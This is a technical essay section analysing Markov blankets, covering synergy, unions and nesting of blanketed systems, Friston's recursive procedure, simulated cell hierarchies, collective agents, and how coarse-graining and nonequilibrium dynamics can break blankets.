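Direct searches struggle partly because of synergy, where variables together carry information that none of them carries separately. Liu and Liu construct a network with four binary variables, here called w, x, y and z. The pair {w,x} is independent of y alone and of z alone, and the pair {y,z} is independent of w alone and of x alone, yet the two pairs are dependent.

Four fair coins, w, x, y and z, that always show an even number of heads have the same pattern. Given w and x, y and z are each still heads half the time. But y and z match exactly when w and x do, so the two pairs share one bit. The effect does not require a strict rule. If the number of heads is even only 90% of the time, every combination is possible and the pairs still share 0.53 bits.

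Synergy violates composition, the converse of decomposition. Under composition, X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | Z together imply X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z. Boege notes that, unlike the intersection rule, composition can fail even when every combination of values is possible. Gaussian distributions always satisfy composition, so a Gaussian model cannot represent this kind of synergy even if the system has it.

The additive blanket is still valid under synergy. A blanket has to screen a system from all external variables jointly, so it accounts for information that only combinations of them carry. In the softened coin example, the boundary of {w} is {x,y,z} and that of {x} is {w,y,z}, so the additive rule correctly gives {y,z} for the pair.

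Synergy makes the search fail. An algorithm that adds one variable at a time finds nothing associated with w, because any two of the coins are independent, so it reports an empty boundary. Liu and Liu's method reduces this risk because it needs composition to hold only for the individual target variables, while the direct search needs it for the entire union. But the coins violate composition even for a single variable, so Liu and Liu's method would fail here too.

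### Unions that leave nothing outside

A union can also lose its external variables without any redundancy. For example, four variables might form a ring, 1, 2, 3, 4 and back to 1, with each tending to take the same value as its two neighbours while every combination of values remains possible. Then {1} has the blanket {2,4}, with 3 external, and {3} has the same blanket, with 1 external. Their union {1,3} also has the blanket {2,4}, but it has no external variables because each system was the other's only external variable. The additive blanket is correct but trivial, since it contains every variable outside the union.

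In general, a variable is external to the union, given the additive blanket, only if it was external to both systems. At least one such variable must exist if the number of variables in A and its blanket, plus the number in A′ and its blanket, is less than the number in the whole model. ALARM meets this condition, because 8 + 7 is less than 37. The four-variable ring does not, because 3 + 3 is more than 4. A ring of seven would meet it for any two single members.

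This kind of failure becomes more likely as the systems grow and as the model includes less of their surroundings. It is therefore a risk when someone proposes a collective blanket for a group of interacting agents and models little besides the agents.

### How sizes and shared information balance

The predicted blankets of an overlap and of a union obey an exact rule of size. Added together, they have as many members as the blankets of the two systems:

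|M| + |N| = |S| + |S′|,

where M is the predicted blanket of the overlap. Consider where a member of S can lie relative to the other system, as in the nine-cell table. If it lies inside A′, it counts towards M. If it is external to A′, it counts towards N. If it belongs to S′ as well, it is in both blankets and counts towards both M and N. The same holds for members of S′, so the totals match. For {3,4,5} and {5,6,7} in the chain, all four blankets have two members.

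Actual boundaries can be smaller than predicted. The boundaries of {4,7} and {4,8} have four members each, or eight in total. The boundary of their union also has four members, but that of their overlap has only two, for a total of six. Under the intersection rule, the boundaries of the union and the overlap never have more members in total than those of the two systems, but they can without the rule. For example, if five separate noisy copies of U replace X, the boundaries of {U} and {U′} still have one member each, while the boundary of {U,U′} has five.

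A matching inequality for information holds in every distribution over variables with finitely many values, duplicates included. Let J(A) be the mutual information between A and all the other variables. Then

J(A) + J(A′) ≥ J(A ∪ A′) + J(A ∩ A′).

Mathematicians call this property submodularity. The proof uses entropy, written H, which measures the uncertainty of a set of variables in bits. J(A) equals the entropy of A plus the entropy of everything outside A, minus the entropy of the whole system.

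H(A) + H(A′) exceeds H(A ∪ A′) + H(A ∩ A′) by I(E; E′ | D), the information that the two non-overlapping parts share once the overlap is known. This difference is at least zero because mutual information is never negative. The same identity applies to the complements of A and A′, whose union is everything outside the overlap and whose intersection is W, the set of variables outside A ∪ A′. For the complements, the difference in entropies is I(E; E′ | W). Adding the two results and subtracting twice the entropy of the whole system from each side gives the inequality.

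In the chain, {3,4,5} and {5,6,7} each share 0.937 bits with their surroundings, about 1.87 bits in total. Their overlap shares 0.742 bits and their union shares 1.012, about 1.75 bits in total.

Since J is never negative, a union shares no more information with its surroundings than its two parts share with theirs in total. The duplicate coins are well within this bound, since J is 0.53 bits for the pair and 1 bit for each coin. Synergy satisfies it too, because the surroundings of w include x, and w shares information with x, y and z taken together. But J measures all the information a system shares with its surroundings, including what passes through its blanket, so a low value does not show that any particular blanket works.

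The inequality is useful to anyone who picks out systems by how little they share with their surroundings. Suppose two sets tie for the lowest J among all the sets that include one chosen variable and exclude another. Their union and their overlap also include the first variable and exclude the second, so neither can have a lower J. By the inequality, neither can have a higher one, so the union and the overlap are as good by this standard as the original two sets.

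## Blankets of blankets: how a higher level is built from a lower one

Combining two blanketed systems keeps every variable of both. But biologists who move from cells to organs usually leave out most of what happens inside each cell and describe the cell by a few properties, such as its voltage or the signals it releases. The proposal that life consists of "Markov blankets of Markov blankets" uses units simplified in this way. These blanketed units become the parts of a larger thing, with some making up its interior and others its blanket, and the same can happen again at the next scale.

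In *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, Friston (2019) turns the proposal into a calculation. He defines a "particle" as a set of internal states together with their blanket, and a "state" as a summary of the blanket of a smaller particle. Each definition relies on the other, so he never has to specify a bottom level.

### Friston's recursive procedure

The calculation proceeds in rounds. It starts from equations of motion, which give each state's rate of change as a function of the states, plus random noise.

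1. Find the couplings. For each pair of states, the analyst works out how much a small change in one alters the rate of change of the other. A matrix A then records which states influence which.
2. Choose some internal states. The analyst picks the most densely coupled state that does not yet belong to a particle and adds the states most closely coupled to it, up to a number set beforehand.
3. Add their blanket. The matrix A + Aᵀ + AᵀA marks each state's parents, its children and the children's other parents. The internal states and their blanket form one particle. The analyst repeats steps 2 and 3 until every state belongs to a particle.
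4. Drop the internal states. Once the blanket is known, the internal states have an expected value. The procedure keeps the effect of that expected value on the blanket and treats any departure from it as noise.
5. Keep only slow combinations of the blanket states, and treat the fast ones as noise too.

The slow combinations are the states of the next level. Their equations have the same form as the original ones, so the analyst can return to step 1.

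Step 4 requires the blanket to screen each interior from the other particles, so that the noise in one particle is independent of the noise in the others. If the screening is incomplete, the noise is correlated across particles, and the equations for the next level no longer have the form the procedure assumes.

As an example of step 5, suppose a particle has two blanket states. On its own, each would decay at a rate of 1 per second, but each also adds 0.9 times its own value to the other's rate of change. Their average then decays at a rate of 0.1 per second and their difference at 1.9 per second. A disturbance to the average lasts about ten seconds, and one to the difference lasts about half a second. The procedure keeps the average and discards the difference, so higher levels are slower than lower ones by construction.

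The same states can be grouped into particles in more than one way. Suppose we treat the arrows of the copying chain as couplings and allow one internal state per particle. If we start with 2, 5 and 8 as the internal states, we get the particles {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}. If we start with 3 and 6, we get {2,3,4} and {5,6,7}, with 1, 8 and 9 left over. Friston acknowledges that any system has a large number of such partitions and that this procedure is one of many ways to find one.

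The procedure also assumes that sparse coupling gives conditional independence and that the screening still holds after the summarising in step 5, both of which need separate proof. The procedure further assumes that a blanket consists of the same states throughout. Friston mentions a candle flame as a difficulty, because the gas molecules at its edge are constantly replaced. The same difficulty arises for living things, which also replace their molecules.

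### What the procedure found in the synthetic soup

Friston applied the procedure to a simulated "primordial soup" of 128 molecules moving on a plane. Each molecule has seven states (896 in total): two for position, two for velocity, and three "electrochemical" states that fluctuate chaotically. Molecules less than one unit apart affect each other's electrochemical states. They attract each other if those states are similar and repel otherwise, and a weak pull towards the centre keeps the soup together.

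In the first round, with one internal state per particle, the procedure sorted the 896 states into 128 particles, which correspond to the molecules. The second round, with four internal states per particle, sorted the molecules into 18 larger particles, only five of which had internal states. The third round, with one internal state per particle, left two particles, only one of which had an internal state.

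The first round recovers units the programmer put in, which is a useful check on the method. The second round is the real test, and its result is mixed. Friston suggests regarding the 18 particles as cells, but 13 of them have no interior. Such particles arise late in the sorting, when all remaining states already belong to the blankets of earlier particles. At four internal states each, the five particles with an interior have at most 20 of the 128 molecules inside them, and the rest are boundary.

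The evidence for blankets at this level is the pattern of zeros in the couplings, averaged over a window of 64 time steps. Since coupling depends on distance and the molecules move, a different window might give different groups. The calculation also does not establish what the groups are. Friston suggests "organelle", "colony of bacteria" and "community" as possible names for the level above the cells, although an organelle is smaller than a cell.

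### Simulated cells with a prior about belonging to a blanket

Friston's procedure looks for levels in a system that has already finished evolving. Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020), in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, tried to show a higher level assembling itself. They simulated 16 cells that move on a plane and release three kinds of chemical signal. Each cell senses its own signals and the other cells' combined signals, which fade with distance.

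A cell's internal states encode the probabilities that it is an internal, an active or a sensory cell of the group. The cell also has built-in "prior beliefs" about what each type releases and senses. The word "belief" is shorthand for numbers in the equations, and Palacios and colleagues stress that the cells only behave as if they were making inferences. The priors are the same for every cell:

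| If the cell is of this type | it releases | and senses signals from |
|---|---|---|
| internal | the internal signal | internal and active cells |
| active | the active signal | all three types |
| sensory | the sensory signal | active and sensory cells |

No cell has a role at the start. Each one adjusts its type probabilities, its release and its position to reduce the mismatch between what it senses and what the priors predict. In the simulation, free energy takes the form of this mismatch.

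The cells settled into a layered cluster, with an internal cell at the centre, active cells around it and sensory cells on the outside. The priors do not specify where the cells should go or how many of each type there should be.

A second simulation added another level, with 16 groups of 16 cells. Each cell had two copies of the same priors, one about its role in its group and one about its group's role in a group of groups. To save computation, Palacios and colleagues simulated the individual cells of only one group and assumed that the other 15 behaved like it on average. A group's role was the average of what its cells' probabilities indicated.

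The groups also arranged themselves into internal, active and sensory groups. In the group with individually simulated cells, the cells took on different local roles almost at once. Their probabilities for the group's own role all converged on "active", but more slowly, and some cells remained uncertain until the final time step.

Small random variations in the cells' starting positions and states did not change the final arrangement of the 16 cells, but Palacios and colleagues also report that starting the cells too far from that arrangement can prevent any bounded structure from forming. The simulations show only the last stage of assembly, which explains both results. Small changes to how fast signals fade or how readily cells move did change the final arrangement, for example by producing more than one internal cell.

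### How much of the result the priors put in

Palacios and colleagues identified the blanket from each cell's inferred type and position. They report no test of whether the blanket makes the inside independent of the outside.

One version of that test would be uninformative. As Palacios and colleagues point out, the simulated group has no external states, so its active and sensory cells together form the trivial blanket of the internal cell. A more demanding version would treat the sensory cells as external and check whether the active cells alone screen them from the internal cell. The table of priors implies that they should. In the equations of motion, however, signals fade exponentially with distance and never reach zero. A signal keeps 14% of its strength at two units and 5% at three, so internal and sensory cells still influence each other directly, though weakly.

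The test would also need the measured quantities to vary. If the cells came completely to rest, these would all be constant, and any set of cells would trivially screen off any other. An analyst would have to measure the small fluctuations around the resting arrangement.

The priors specify which cells signal to which, with no signalling between internal and sensory cells. The simulation then finds a spatial arrangement that fits this pattern. Because signals fade with distance, internal and sensory cells have to stay apart, and active cells can fill the gap between them. The layers and the number of cells in each are therefore results of the simulation, but the blanket pattern is an input.

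Even more of the structure is built into the priors at the higher level. Each cell has a second copy of the table for the group of groups, and the programmers decided which cells belong to which group. The simulation shows that two levels of blanket-like organisation are compatible and can form together, but not that cells equipped only for the lower level would produce a higher one.

Palacios and colleagues accept much of this. They call the priors "carefully crafted" and write that free energy minimisation alone does not make an ensemble organise hierarchically. They attribute the priors to natural selection, so the explanation for why cells are equipped for a higher level has to come from evolution. They also propose blocking the formation of higher-level blankets and comparing the free energy with and without them. Another useful control would be to change the table, for instance by letting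 internal and sensory cells sense each other, and see whether layers still form.

### The claim that blankets reach into the environment

*The Markov blankets of life*, which shares several authors with the simulation study, makes the broader claim that autonomous systems, which regulate themselves in a changing environment, consist of blankets of blankets. The nesting extends down to the cell and its organelles, up to the whole organism, and "all the way out to include elements of the local environment", so the boundary of a living system does not have to be its skin or membrane.

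On this account, autonomy requires more than a blanket. The paper's example is two pendulum clocks hanging from a movable beam. The clocks synchronize because each moves the beam and the beam moves the other, and once the beam's motion is known, the two are independent. So a pendulum has a blanket, and it also meets the minimal definition of "active inference", the process by which a system's internal and active states reduce free energy. The paper calls this "mere" active inference.

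"Adaptive" active inference also requires a model of the future. An animal that cannot swim has to stay out of the river without first trying to swim, so it must be able to predict the consequences of actions it has not taken. The paper links autonomy to nested blankets mainly because, on its account, such a model has several layers, each with its own blanket.

The paper also infers that organs have blankets from the fact that we can tell them apart. The conclusion is true but uninformative, because every part of a blanketed system has a blanket, including half a liver with some lung. Adding a web to a spider also gives a set that has a blanket, but so does adding a random pebble, as long as enough of the surroundings remains external. The existence of a blanket therefore doesn't determine whether the web belongs to the spider.

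Under a further condition in the paper, we can speak meaningfully of a collective blanket only when the behaviour of the whole feeds back on the parts and keeps the whole going. This might include the web, which the spider builds and which feeds the spider, but exclude the pebble. Applying the condition would require a way to measure the feedback and a threshold for how much is enough.

### Neurons, columns and brain networks

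The brain is a natural place to look for nested blankets, because neuroscientists already divide it into units at several scales. Hipólito, Ramstead and colleagues (2020), in *Markov blankets in the brain*, use standard mathematical models of neural activity to assign the four roles at three scales:

| Role | Neuron | Cortical column | Brain-wide network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | conductance of the receiving neuron | stellate cells and interneurons of one column | visual networks |
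| Active | voltage of the receiving neuron | superficial pyramidal cells of the same column | attention networks |
| Sensory | voltage of the sending neurons | deep pyramidal cells of a second column | default mode network |
| External | conductance of the sending neurons | stellate cells and interneurons of the second column | sensorimotor network |

A cortical column is a small vertical unit of the brain's outer layer. Conductance measures how easily ions pass through a neuron's channels. In the equations for two connected neurons, one neuron's conductance depends on the other's voltage but not directly on the other's conductance, so the voltages can serve as the blanket.

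In this scheme, a unit's sensory states belong to other units. A neuron's blanket includes the voltages of the neurons that send it signals, and a column's blanket includes cells from another column. Hipólito and colleagues therefore warn against equating a neuron's blanket with its cell membrane. The blanket also changes with the situation. When an experimenter injects current into a single neuron, the current is the sensory state and the experimenter is external.

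The table shows that the same pattern of influence can be found at three scales, but not that each level follows from the one below. To show that, one would have to derive the cortical columns from the neurons by dropping the neurons' conductances and keeping slow combinations of their voltages, as in Friston's procedure. Hipólito and colleagues instead assign the roles separately at each scale.

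The assignment of roles is least certain for the brain-wide networks. Hipólito and colleagues caution against taking the anatomy too seriously and say that visual and sensorimotor networks could equally well swap roles. They also started from known equations of motion, whereas in most practical settings a researcher would have to estimate the couplings from data.

In *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle*, Ramstead, Hesp and colleagues (2020) propose that "neuronal packets", groups of neurons within a shared blanket, can jointly represent features of a stimulus. In their simulations, information about a stimulus could be recovered from the activity of such groups. As in the simulations of Palacios and colleagues, this result depends on giving all the simulated neurons the right kind of model.

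### When a group of agents counts as one agent

*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026) states three conditions under which a group of active inference agents is itself an active inference agent. Engineers who build large systems from small ones need conditions they can check in advance. If these three hold, engineers can use the same methods at both levels.

- E1, coupling through blankets: agents influence each other only through their blankets and a shared medium. One agent's internal states affect its actions, which affect the medium, which affects another agent's senses and then its internal states.
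- E2, separated timescales: what happens inside each agent is faster than the interaction between agents, so that averages can replace the fast fluctuations.
- E3, a collective steady state: the probabilities of the group's various states, taken together with those of its surroundings, do not change over time.

De Vries divides each agent's senses and actions into inward-facing ones, which connect it to other members of the group, and outward-facing ones, which connect it to the rest of the world. The states external to each agent divide in the same way, into the medium between the agents and the world beyond. The group's four kinds of states are then as follows, with a team of football-playing robots as the example:

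| Role for the group | States that play it | In the football team |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory | all outward-facing senses | camera and lidar readings |
| Active | all outward-facing actions | running and kicking |
| Internal | the agents' internal states, their inward-facing senses and actions, and the medium | players' estimates and plans, gestures to teammates, passing lanes |
| External | the world beyond | the ball, the opponents and the edges of the pitch |

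This construction builds the higher-level blanket from the outward-facing part of every member's blanket, unlike the simulated cell clusters, where whole cells act as the blanket for other cells. The higher-level blanket resembles the additive blanket of a union, except that the inward-facing parts of the members' blankets and the medium are now internal.

### A leak through the medium

As stated, E1 does not ensure that the outward-facing states screen the group's interior from the world beyond, although De Vries writes that it does. E1 restricts only how one agent influences another, so the medium and the world beyond could still influence each other directly. The agents' own blankets don't rule this out either, because the medium and the world beyond are both external to each agent, and a blanket does not restrict how external variables affect one another.

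The football team shows what can go wrong. Suppose a defender is equally likely to stand in either of two places, one of which is in the passing lane between two players. Nine times in ten, the lane is blocked if the defender is in it and open otherwise. Neither player's camera can see the defender, and neither player has moved yet. Each player perceives the lane through inward-facing senses, its internal states depend only on what it senses, and the players influence each other only by gestures. So each player has an exact blanket, and E1 holds.

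The defender's position is external to the team, and the state of the lane is internal. The two share 0.53 bits of information. The team's outward-facing senses and actions carry no information about the defender, so all 0.53 bits bypass the team's blanket.

Better cameras reduce the leak but don't eliminate it. If each player's camera shows the defender's position correctly nine times in ten, with independent errors, the lane still carries 0.12 bits about the defender beyond what the two cameras together supply. The leak also reaches the players' internal states. If one player's inward-facing sense detects the state of the lane correctly nine times in ten, and the player's internal states record the reading, those states carry 0.07 bits about the defender beyond what both cameras supply.

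The other two conditions, E2 and E3, do not prevent the leak. Both can hold if the defender switches places occasionally, equally often in each direction, while the lane responds quickly and the players' perception is faster still. The team and its surroundings then have a steady state (E3), and what happens inside each player is faster than what passes between them (E2). If the cameras cannot see the defender, averaging over time makes the leak worse. The lane's random errors cancel out, and its average state reveals the defender's position almost completely, so the leak approaches 1 bit.

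Information can also leak outwards. De Vries counts a gesture to a teammate as an inward-facing action, which makes it internal to the team. If a defender sees the gesture and reacts, an internal state has directly influenced an external one.

De Vries presents the football team as a schematic illustration and does not claim to have derived its blanket. The division into medium and world beyond could be read as tacitly assuming that the two don't interact. This assumption must be stated as a separate condition, because calling a variable part of the medium does not remove its couplings. No state in the group's interior, including the medium, may directly influence the world beyond or be directly influenced by it. If we draw the system as an undirected graph, then under this condition all of the interior's outside neighbours are outward-facing senses and actions, and these form a blanket.

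Whether a group can meet this condition depends on the medium through which its members interact. Robots that coordinate over a private radio link might meet it as long as no one jams the link. Football players can't, because opponents are allowed to stand in passing lanes.

The alternative is to move the exposed part of the medium into the blanket. In the example, the lane becomes one of the team's sensory states. Once the lane and the camera readings are known, the rest of the team carries no further information about the defender, so the leak is zero. If the players' inward-facing actions can also change the lane, those actions must count as active states, because internal states must not directly influence sensory ones. The team then has a valid blanket, but part of it lies between the players, in the space they use to coordinate.

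## Whether a blanket survives a change of scale

Friston's procedure passes only a few slowly changing combinations of each particle's blanket states on to the next level. The higher-level blankets therefore consist of summaries, and a summary of variables that screen two things from each other may not keep those two things screened from each other.

### Dropping variables and blurring them

Removing a variable from a model links all its neighbours, because each carries information about the missing variable and, through it, about the others. An inner variable in a chain has two neighbours, so removing it adds one link and leaves a shorter chain. Removing the even-numbered variables from the copying chain leaves the chain 1, 3, 5, 7, 9. Each variable in it matches the next 82% of the time, and {3} has the blanket {1,5}.

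Removing points from a square grid creates new links. Each point has four neighbours, and removing it creates six links among them. Removing every second point, like the black squares of a chessboard, leaves each remaining point with eight neighbours. A second round can link every remaining point to every other, because the points removed in that round form a connected network across the grid. Links between distant points are weak but generally not zero.

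Dropping or averaging variables can break a blanket only if it changes the blanket's own variables. If A ⊥ R | S, then dropping variables from A or R, or replacing each set by averages of its own variables, leaves the two sets independent given S.

A Gaussian example shows how much can be lost. Suppose x₁ and x₃ each have a correlation of 0.8 with x₂, all three have unit variance, and x₂ screens the other two from each other. The correlation between x₁ and x₃ is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which amounts to 0.38 bits of shared information. Now replace x₂ by a summary y, equal to x₂ plus independent noise of variance 1. Since y has variance 2, knowing it removes 0.8²/2 = 0.32 from the covariance of x₁ and x₃ and from each of their variances. The correlation that remains, called the partial correlation, is

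(0.64 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.47.

The leak is −½ log₂(1 − 0.47²), or about 0.18 bits, so y screens off only about half of what x₁ and x₃ share.

Adding blanket variables together can introduce the same noise as a faulty instrument. Suppose the blanket also contains a variable of unit variance that is unrelated to the other three. If someone keeps only the sum of the two blanket variables, the figures are exactly the same. The leak shrinks quickly as the noise decreases, to 0.014 bits at a noise variance of 0.1.

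The chain rule for mutual information gives a general limit. If T is a summary of an exact blanket S, then

I(A; R | T) ≤ I(A; S | T),

and the same holds with A and R exchanged. The leak can't exceed the information about the inside that the summary loses, or the information about the outside that it loses, whichever is smaller. A summary is therefore safe if it keeps everything the blanket carries about just one of the two sides. In the example, y loses 0.46 bits about x₁ and as much about x₃, so the limit allows a leak, and there is one.

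### The two steps of the recursive construction

Let bⱼ be the blanket states of particle j and μⱼ its internal states. Assume for now that the steady state respects the graph, so that each blanket really does screen its particle's interior from all the other particles. We can then write the joint probability as

p = Φ(b₁, …, b_J) × φ₁(μ₁, b₁) × … × φ_J(μ_J, b_J),

where Φ contains the links between blanket states and φⱼ the links that involve the interior of particle j. Summing over the values of μⱼ turns φⱼ into a function of bⱼ alone. Dropping the internal states can therefore create new links only within a particle's own blanket. The next level treats that blanket as a unit, so no particle gains a neighbour, and this step is harmless.

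The fast combinations of blanket states, or fast modes, are riskier to drop because they belong to the blanket. If a fast mode interacts with two neighbouring particles, dropping it links those particles directly.

Two neighbours can be added to the particle with two blanket states whose average decays at 0.1 per second and whose difference decays at 1.9. Each neighbour is a single state that would decay at 1 per second on its own. One interacts with the first blanket state and the other with the second, at strength 0.3 in both directions, and all four states receive independent noise of equal strength. The neighbours then have 0.77 bits of mutual information, which falls to zero given both blanket states and to 0.0004 bits given only their average.

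Suppose both neighbours respond to the difference instead. Each interacts with the first blanket state at strength 0.6 and with the second at strength −0.6. The particle's own decay rates are the same as before, but its average carries no information about either neighbour. Keeping the average and dropping the difference leaks 0.34 bits, which is all the information the neighbours share.

In linear systems like these, with symmetric couplings and equal noise, dropping a fast mode creates a link of strength c₁c₂/κ between its two neighbours, where c₁ and c₂ are their couplings to the mode and κ is its decay rate. Timescale separation keeps the leak small when the link's strength is small compared with the neighbours' own decay rates. A weak link leaks in proportion to the square of its strength, so doubling κ cuts the leak to about a quarter. Fast decay is not enough if the couplings are strong,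 and it helps little if the mode receives strong noise, because the mode can then still fluctuate widely.

Friston's equations have the same problem. Each particle's fast modes enter the noise of the others, so a mode that affects two particles gives them correlated noise. Friston's "ensemble assumption" removes this source of correlation by supposing that the particles are similar enough that the fast modes of one do not couple to the slow modes of another. The second example violates that assumption. In a footnote, Friston also acknowledges that he ignores some correlations in the higher-level noise for simplicity, and suggests that a change of coordinates could deal with them.

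### When block spins lose their blankets

Physicists use a similar operation, called renormalisation, to study matter at different scales. A standard test case is the Ising model, a grid of spins that point up or down and tend to align with their nearest neighbours, more strongly at low temperature. In two dimensions, a spin's blanket is its four nearest neighbours. A renormalisation map replaces the spins with a smaller number of "block spins", for instance by giving each square block the direction of most of its spins.

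Physicists usually assume that the block spins again follow a Gibbs measure. This is a probability distribution in which an energy, made up of interactions between spins, fixes the odds for any finite group of spins given the rest. Van Enter, Fernández and Sokal (1992), in *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations*, prove that this assumption can fail. They allow interactions of any range among any number of spins, as long as the strengths have a finite sum. At low temperature, no such interaction describes the block spins produced by several standard maps:

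- keeping only every second spin in each direction, or every third and so on, in two or more dimensions;
- averaging over blocks with an even number of spins per side, also in two or more dimensions;
- taking a majority vote in 7 × 7 blocks in two dimensions.

The averaging result holds for a magnetic field of any strength, so the original system does not have to be at a phase transition. A follow-up, *Pathological Behavior of Renormalization-Group Maps at High Fields*, extends the findings to temperatures above the transition.

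The failure comes from the spins that the map hides. Fixing the block spins in a suitable pattern can leave the hidden spins with two stable overall arrangements, and distant block spins can determine which one they take. That arrangement then affects the block spin at the centre, even though all the block spins in between are fixed. No ring of block spins of finite thickness is a blanket for the central one, although four spins were enough in the original grid.

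These theorems do not show that coarse-graining usually destroys blankets in practice. They concern infinite grids, and a finite set of block spins always has some energy function that describes it. The special patterns have probability zero, and patterns that match them over a large region are rare, so the average leak in bits may be tiny. Other proofs show that at high temperature the block spins follow a Gibbs measure, but they still need not have small blankets, because a Gibbs measure can include interactions of unlimited range.

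### Levels that predict themselves

For systems whose next state depends only on the present one, the classical condition for a higher level to be exactly self-contained is lumpability. Suppose a cell has two resting states, a and b, and an active state, and an observer records only "resting" or "active". If the cell has a 20% chance of becoming active in the next second from either resting state, the observer can forecast the record from its present entry alone, and knowing whether the cell is in a or b does not improve the forecast. If the chance is 10% from a and 30% from b, knowing which resting state the cell is in does improve it.

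Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, extend this idea to processes with memory. They compare self-contained levels to software, which follows its own rules whatever the details of the hardware, and define three kinds of closure:

- A level is informationally closed if the detailed past predicts the level's future no better than the level's own past does.
- It is causally closed if the distinctions in the detailed past that matter for its future are all visible at the level itself.
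- It is computationally closed if the simplest machine that predicts the level is a coarse-graining of the simplest machine that predicts the detailed system.

They prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. When the higher level is a function of the system's present state, both imply computational closure, but computational closure doesn't imply either of them. To find closed levels, they group all pasts that give the same forecast into "causal states" and look for ways to lump these states together. If a lumping works for all starting conditions (strong lumpability), the resulting level is informationally and causally closed. If it works only for particular starting conditions (weak lumpability), only computational closure is certain.

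Closure is a kind of screening between levels. Given a level's own past, the details underneath add no information about its future. A blanket separates an inside from an outside at the same level, and neither property guarantees the other.

A level can be closed without having the expected blanket. In the Gaussian example where y is the sum of two blanket variables, suppose that none of the variables ever changes. The summaries then predict their own future perfectly, as do the invariant quantities that Rosas and colleagues discuss, but y still leaks 0.18 bits. Three unconnected cells of the kind described above, with activation chances of 10% and 30%, show the reverse, a blanket without closure. Their records are independent, so any one trivially screens off the other two from each other, but no record is closed.

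Closure is useful because an analyst can model the dynamics at a closed level without measuring the details underneath. Finding out whether that level has useful blankets takes a separate test on its own variables.

### Sparse coupling away from equilibrium

The derivation for Friston's procedure assumed that the steady state has the conditional independences that the graph implies. In systems held away from equilibrium, such as living things, this assumption can fail even before any variables are summarised.

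Three states x, b and y each decay at 1 per second and receive independent noise of equal strength. Both x and y follow b with strength 0.5, but neither influences b or the other. The state b is not an exact blanket between x and y, even though it is their only connection. They share 0.0090 bits of mutual information, and 0.0025 bits remain once the present value of b is known. This is because x and y also depend on past values of b, which its present value does not fully reveal. If x and y also influence b with the same strength, the system is in equilibrium and b screens them from each other exactly.

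In effect, the present state of a blanket b is a summary of its history. The variables x and y are independent given the entire history of b. The same holds in Friston's fourfold scheme if the noises are independent and the inside and outside start out independent given the blanket.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, analyse this problem for linear systems in general. In a Gaussian steady state, two variables are independent given all the others exactly when the corresponding entry in the inverse of the covariance matrix is zero. They expand that entry in powers of the coupling strength. To first order, the right sparse coupling gives a blanket. To second order, an internal and an external state have a link proportional to

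Σ (influence of blanket state k on the internal state) × (influence of k on the external state),

summed over all blanket states k. The terms cancel only for special parameter values. In one-way loops, and in systems with two layers of blanket states, the leak appears only at higher orders. It disappears at all strengths if the couplings are perfectly symmetric, but Aguilera and colleagues point out that organisms typically interact with their surroundings asymmetrically.

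*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022) tests two nonlinear models with six variables each. One consists of two coupled Lorenz systems, a standard example of chaos. Friston and others had earlier found a blanket in this model after approximating its steady state by a Gaussian. Aguilera and colleagues simulated 10 million trajectories and sorted each variable's values into 25 bins. The inside and outside remained dependent given the blanket, while an uncoupled control showed almost no dependence.

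This result has a weakness, because binning the blanket variables also blurs them, which can cause a leak by itself. The uncoupled control cannot detect this, because its two halves share no information that could leak.

The other model avoids the problem because its probabilities can be calculated exactly. It has six spins that update one at a time, with no direct coupling between inside and outside. The leak is zero when the couplings are equal and symmetric, but when they are random and asymmetric, it generally grows with entropy production, a measure of how much the process differs from its time reversal. This pattern held across 10,000 random sets of couplings and was most noticeable near the transition between order and disorder. Aguilera and Buckley (2022) conclude in their commentary *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* that blankets are "highly unusual"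 in living systems.

### Whether large systems are different

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, replied to the analysis of linear systems. They accept that sparse coupling does not guarantee a blanket in general, and work out when it does. Their answer depends on solenoidal flow, the part of a system's motion that circulates around the steady state without moving towards more probable states. They consider Gaussian steady states in which this flow does not connect internal or active states with sensory or external ones. Inside and outside are then independent given the blanket exactly when

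Q × H = 0,

where the matrix Q describes the solenoidal coupling between external and sensory states, and H describes the dependence between sensory and internal states given everything else. If there is no solenoidal coupling between the groups, sparse coupling guarantees a blanket.

They also argue that blankets become likely in large systems. If most interactions are local, most entries of Q and H are zero, and two long lists of mostly zeros rarely have nonzero entries in the same place. The products in the condition should then vanish with a probability that approaches one as the number of variables grows. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) uses results of this kind to argue that "essentially all physical systems feature Markov blankets" and that the counterexamples are special to small systems. Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge that the six-variable tests can't settle this.

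The argument from size is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the nonzero entries fall at random. Local interactions cluster at the boundary, where the same blanket states interact with both sides. Adding a million variables that do not interact with x, b or y leaves the leak of 0.0025 bits unchanged. A larger system has a larger share of pairs that are independent given the rest, because most pairs are far apart, but a blanket requires independence for every pair across the boundary, including the closest ones. Assuming that H is mostly zeros also assumes much of the conclusion, since a zero in H is a conditional independence.

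Approximate screening is more plausible than exact screening for large systems. Dalton Sakthivadivel (2022) calls approximate boundaries "weak Markov blankets" and studies them in high-dimensional, sparsely coupled systems. If influence fades with distance, conditioning on a thick enough boundary should leave the two sides only weakly dependent, even when no thin boundary screens them off exactly.

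### A test on spots that divide

In October 2026, Pearson published a simulation of self-replicating chemical spots that bears on both claims. The model has two chemicals on a grid of 1,024 × 1,024 points, or about two million variables, and diffusion and reactions act only locally. Pearson used image segmentation to find the spots in 500 snapshots of one long run, which gave 96,315 observations. He repeated part of the analysis on 2,500 shorter runs.

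Pearson's two thin boundaries were the flow across a spot's edge and the concentrations there. Neither screened the core from the surroundings, and conditioning on the flow increased the dependence between core and surroundings. By the weaker standard of linear correlation, the flow accounted for 38–40% of the variance they share. So a large system with local interactions does not automatically have a thin blanket made of such simple quantities.

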